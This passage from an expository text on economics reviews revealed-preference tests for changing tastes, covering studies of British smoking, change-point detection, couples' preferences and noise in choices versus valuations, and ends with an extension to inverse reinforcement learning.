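The second condition keeps the base utility from falling as the shopper buys more of the good. The method then looks for the shifts with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy all the inequalities. Because utility has no natural zero or unit, the observer has to fix v₁ and λ₁. The observer also sets α₁ = 0 to measure every shift from the shopper's tastes in the first period.

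Suppose the observer thinks the shopper's taste for tea changed, and sets v₁ = 0 and λ₁ = 1. The first week gives v₂ ≤ −1, and the second gives α₂ ≥ λ₂ − v₂, which is at least λ₂ + 1. Since α₂ can't exceed 2λ₂, λ₂ must be at least 1, and the smallest possible shift is α₂ = 2. Adams and colleagues express such shifts as a "virtual price", c_t − α_t/λ_t, which is the price at which someone with the base tastes would have bought the same basket. Here it is 2 − 2/1 = 0, so in the second week she shopped as if tea were free.

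If the observer thinks her taste for coffee changed, a fall of just over 1 in coffee's marginal utility is enough to explain her choices. The size of the smallest shift therefore depends on which taste the observer thinks changed. The observer also cannot compare the shift with the efficiency index to see which explanation requires the smaller adjustment, because the shift is a change in utility per packet and the index is a share of a budget.

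Adams and colleagues prove that limiting the change in taste to one good usually rules out nothing. If the shopper buys a different amount of that good in every period, changes in her taste for it can explain any record, however many other goods she buys. If the good's virtual price is high enough in every period, it dominates the cost of every basket, so one basket costs more than another exactly when it contains more of the good. All her revealed preferences then run from more of the good to less, so they can't form a cycle.

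The argument can fail if she buys the same amount of tobacco in several periods, for instance none after giving up smoking, because her purchases of everything else in those periods must then satisfy GARP on their own. Outside this case, the observer can always find taste changes that fit, so only their size is informative.

### Tobacco, prices and education

Adams and colleagues used the method to ask whether higher prices could explain the fall in British smoking between 1980 and 2000. They took survey data for every second year on people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, and divided them by whether they had stayed at school past the minimum leaving age. Within each group they followed the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of tobacco's share of spending, and called these light, moderate and heavy smokers. The survey reached different households each year, so they had to assume that people kept their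 rank in this distribution.

They also adjusted total spending so that the budget lines would cross. Along that path, the estimated percentages of spending on tobacco were:

| Smokers | Less educated, 1980 | Less educated, 2000 | More educated, 1980 | More educated, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Moderate | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Heavy | 10.7 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |

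Adams and colleagues conclude that the price rise alone can't explain the fall for any of the six groups. The tastes of more educated people shifted further away from tobacco. The difference between the education groups was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy smokers. When Adams and colleagues also divided people by how much they drank, the difference was significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. The tastes of people who both smoked and drank heavily hardly changed.

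The conclusion about prices is less direct than it sounds. The analysis has only two goods, tobacco and all other non-durables, so a shopper can violate GARP only by buying more of a good when its relative price is higher. A steady fall in tobacco purchases during a steady rise in tobacco's price never violates GARP, however large the fall. The analysis must therefore need taste change to explain either periods when a group bought more tobacco despite a higher price, or comparisons between groups. Adams and colleagues gave all six groups the same base utility and measured every shift from the tastes of less educated heavy smokers in 1980, so part of what they measured is how people differed to begin with.

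The method also can't separate a change in taste from a change in knowledge. In 1984, 45.2% of more educated people and 39.8% of less educated people believed that smoking causes heart disease. By 1996, the figures were 83.3% and 72.4%. (The paper also gives 25.8% for the whole 1984 sample, which is below both groups and can't be right if they made up that sample.) Someone who quits smoking after learning this may still want the same things as before, pleasure and good health. By the definitions used here, only her beliefs would have changed, but a change in her objective would give the same α.

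### One change at an unknown date

GARP ignores the order of the purchases, so an observer who shuffled the weeks would get the same result. Aprem and Krishnamurthy make use of the order by allowing a single change. The agent has utility v(x) before an unknown time τ and v(x) + α·x from τ onwards, where α now contains a positive shift for every good. The record fits this model if there are numbers v_t, λ_t > 0 and α such that

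$$v_s \le v_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t) \quad \text{for } t < \tau,$$

$$v_s \le v_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t) - \alpha\cdot(x_s - x_t) \quad \text{for } t \ge \tau,$$

and no good's shift exceeds λ_t times its price at any time from τ onwards. For a given τ these conditions are linear, so a computer can check each possible date in turn.

A change in the shopper's preferences between the two weeks fits the tea and coffee record. Suppose that in a third week the prices return to (1, 2) and she buys her first basket again. No single change now fits, because the second and third weeks contradict each other if the change came before the second week, and the first and second do if it came after. If her taste could change every week, changes in her taste for tea alone would still fit. Limiting the number of changes therefore makes the model testable.

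Finding a date that fits doesn't show that anything changed, though, because a record that already satisfies GARP will usually fit almost any date, with shifts close to zero.

The contradiction could also be a mistake in the record. Aprem and Krishnamurthy assume that the observer sees each quantity with independent Gaussian noise, and describe an existing test for a single stable utility under this noise. It finds the smallest slack Φ for which

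$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(y_s - y_t) + \lambda_t \Phi$$

has a solution, where y_t is the recorded basket. If the true baskets satisfy Afriat's inequalities, this slack can't exceed M, the largest value of p_t·(w_t − w_s) over all pairs of different times, where w_t is the noise in the record at time t. The observer calculates the probability that M is at least as large as the slack found, and rejects a stable utility if this probability is below a chosen level, say 5%. Because the slack never exceeds M when utility is stable, the rate of false alarms is at most that level.

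For the tea and coffee shopper, the slack is 1, the amount she seemed to waste each week. If each recorded quantity has a standard error of one packet, M reaches 1 about 73% of the time, so the contradiction is no evidence against a stable preference. If the standard error is a tenth of a packet, M reaches 1 only about 0.2% of the time.

Aprem and Krishnamurthy derive a lower bound on this probability that can be computed without simulation. For the larger standard error, the bound is 54%. They propose rejecting a stable utility when the slack is large enough to make the bound small. But a lower bound can only show that the probability is too high to reject a stable utility, although in this example the bound is close to the probability itself when the noise is small.

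They extend their change-point method to noisy records and apply it to Yahoo! data on internet searches. They model a searcher as someone who gets as much useful information as possible from limited time and attention, and they report that changes in the outside world showed up as changes in the utility behind the searches. This is useful for detecting such events, but news can change what people search for without changing what they ultimately want.

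### Single people and couples

Hubner asks whether people in couples have the same preferences as single people. This is hard to test because surveys record what a couple buys together, but not who wanted what. Hubner therefore matches each couple with a single man and a single woman, and tests whether the couple's purchases would make sense if the partners had the preferences the two single people revealed.

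With three goods and three periods, GARP comparisons sort single people into 64 types and a related axiom sorts couples into 512. That makes 2,097,152 possible combinations, of which only 2,996 are compatible with stable preferences. The test then asks whether some mixture of those 2,996 could produce the observed frequencies of each type. A low p-value is evidence against stability:

| Panel | Sets of periods tested | Sets with p below 0.05 | Range of p-values | Single people per set |
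|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 1 | 1 | 0.000 | 463 |
| Russian | 10 | 2 | 0.002 to 0.176 | 212 to 308 |
| Spanish | 10 | 4 | 0.004 to 0.498 | 4 to 15 |

Hubner reads this as evidence against stable preferences in all three panels. The Dutch result is strong, but the other two are mixed. Their sets of periods overlap, so the rejections aren't independent. A handful of single people is far too few for a reliable test. Results were also less clear for goods that couples share, such as housing and transport.

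Even the Dutch result doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. Hubner compares different people and never observes anyone entering or leaving a relationship. If people who like going out are more likely to find a partner, people with and without partners will have different preferences even if nobody's preferences change. The null hypothesis assumes neither this kind of selection nor any change in preferences, so either could cause a rejection.

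The same data contain a more direct sign of instability. Of the 463 Dutch single people, 83 (18%) violated GARP in just three observations. In the Russian panel, at most about 2% of single people violated it in any set of periods, perhaps because prices there varied too little to expose contradictions. Hubner's test assumes that each person's preferences are stable over the three periods, which is doubtful for those 83 people unless they made mistakes or the survey recorded their spending wrongly.

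### When noise explains a gap between choices and valuations

People often seem to prefer one option when they choose between two and the other when they put a price on each. In about 72% of 323 earlier experiments, more people chose the safer option than put a higher price on it. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* works out how much of this gap could occur if preferences are stable but choices and prices are both noisy.

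Suppose a lottery is worth 10 to someone. When she chooses between the lottery and a sure amount, she acts as if the lottery were worth 10 plus noise with a standard deviation of 4. When she states its value, the standard deviation is 2. If both kinds of noise are normal, the results depend on the sure amount:

| Sure amount | Chance she chooses it | Chance she values the lottery below it |
|---|---|---|
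| 8 | 31% | 16% |
| 12 | 69% | 84% |

She looks more cautious in her choices at 8 and more cautious in her valuations at 12, although her preference is the same throughout. Under the standard test, the two percentages should be equal, but this is only justified if both kinds of answer are equally noisy.

The size of the gap that noise can explain depends on what the observer assumes about the noise. If the noise only has to average zero, it can explain any pair of percentages. If each person's noise is also symmetric, each person's two percentages must be on the same side of 50%. In a group of people with different preferences and different noise, the two percentages can then be up to 50 points apart. Only 3% of the earlier experiments had a gap significantly larger than that, and none of the 424 newer ones did. If preferences are also symmetric across people and unrelated to the noise, the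 group's percentages must be on the same side of 50% too. Even then, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones significantly violated this condition.

The newer experiments allow the stronger test mentioned earlier, which predicts people's choices from their own valuations. The test has to account for extreme valuations being partly noise. If the average person values a lottery at 10 and someone states 14, her true value is probably somewhere in between, so she should take a sure 14 more than half the time. People who state a below-average valuation should take a sure amount equal to it less than half the time, but they took it 55% of the time.

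When the researchers assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed, they rejected equal average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. But the differences had no consistent direction, with choices more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the rest. Valuations were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean, so some of the rejections may be evidence against the assumption of normality rather than against stable preferences.

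### From baskets to sequences of decisions

Symmetric noise can't move a percentage across 50%, just as a lower β can't change which road a commuter takes more often. The theorem on taste change also has a counterpart in the commuter example, where an observer who lets only the commuter's liking for road A vary, but lets it vary every morning, can explain any sequence of choices. Restricting the change to one part of the reward is therefore not enough. The observer also has to limit how much that part changes or, as in the search for the fewest switches, how often.

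GARP cannot distinguish the two commuters at the fork. Both roads are available on the same terms every morning, so indifference explains both commuters' choices, as it does in standard IRL. Tolls would make a test possible. If a commuter pays 2 to use A on one morning and refuses to pay 1 for it on another, no fixed preference between the roads explains both choices.

The tests also assume that the value of a purchase doesn't depend on earlier or later ones. If the shopper expects tea to cost 4 next week, buying extra at 2 is sensible even though it cost only 1 the week before. Under GARP, her stockpiling would be a contradiction. Adams and colleagues assume that utility in one period doesn't depend on purchases in another, and they left two years between observations partly to weaken the effect of smoking habits. In a sequential problem, however, the agent chooses today's action partly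 for its effect on tomorrow's options.

An observer can allow for this by treating a whole policy as the basket. The basket contains the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and the policy's value is the sum of these numbers weighted by the rewards. A change in the transition probabilities then changes which baskets the agent can have, much as a change in prices does for a shopper. But the observer has to watch long enough to estimate a policy in each environment, whereas a shopper reveals a basket in a single trip. The numbers in every basket also add up to 1/(1 − γ), so no policy offers more of everything. The assumption that more is better therefore no longer excludes a constant reward, under which all policies are equally good, and every record passes the test unless the observer rules that reward out separately.
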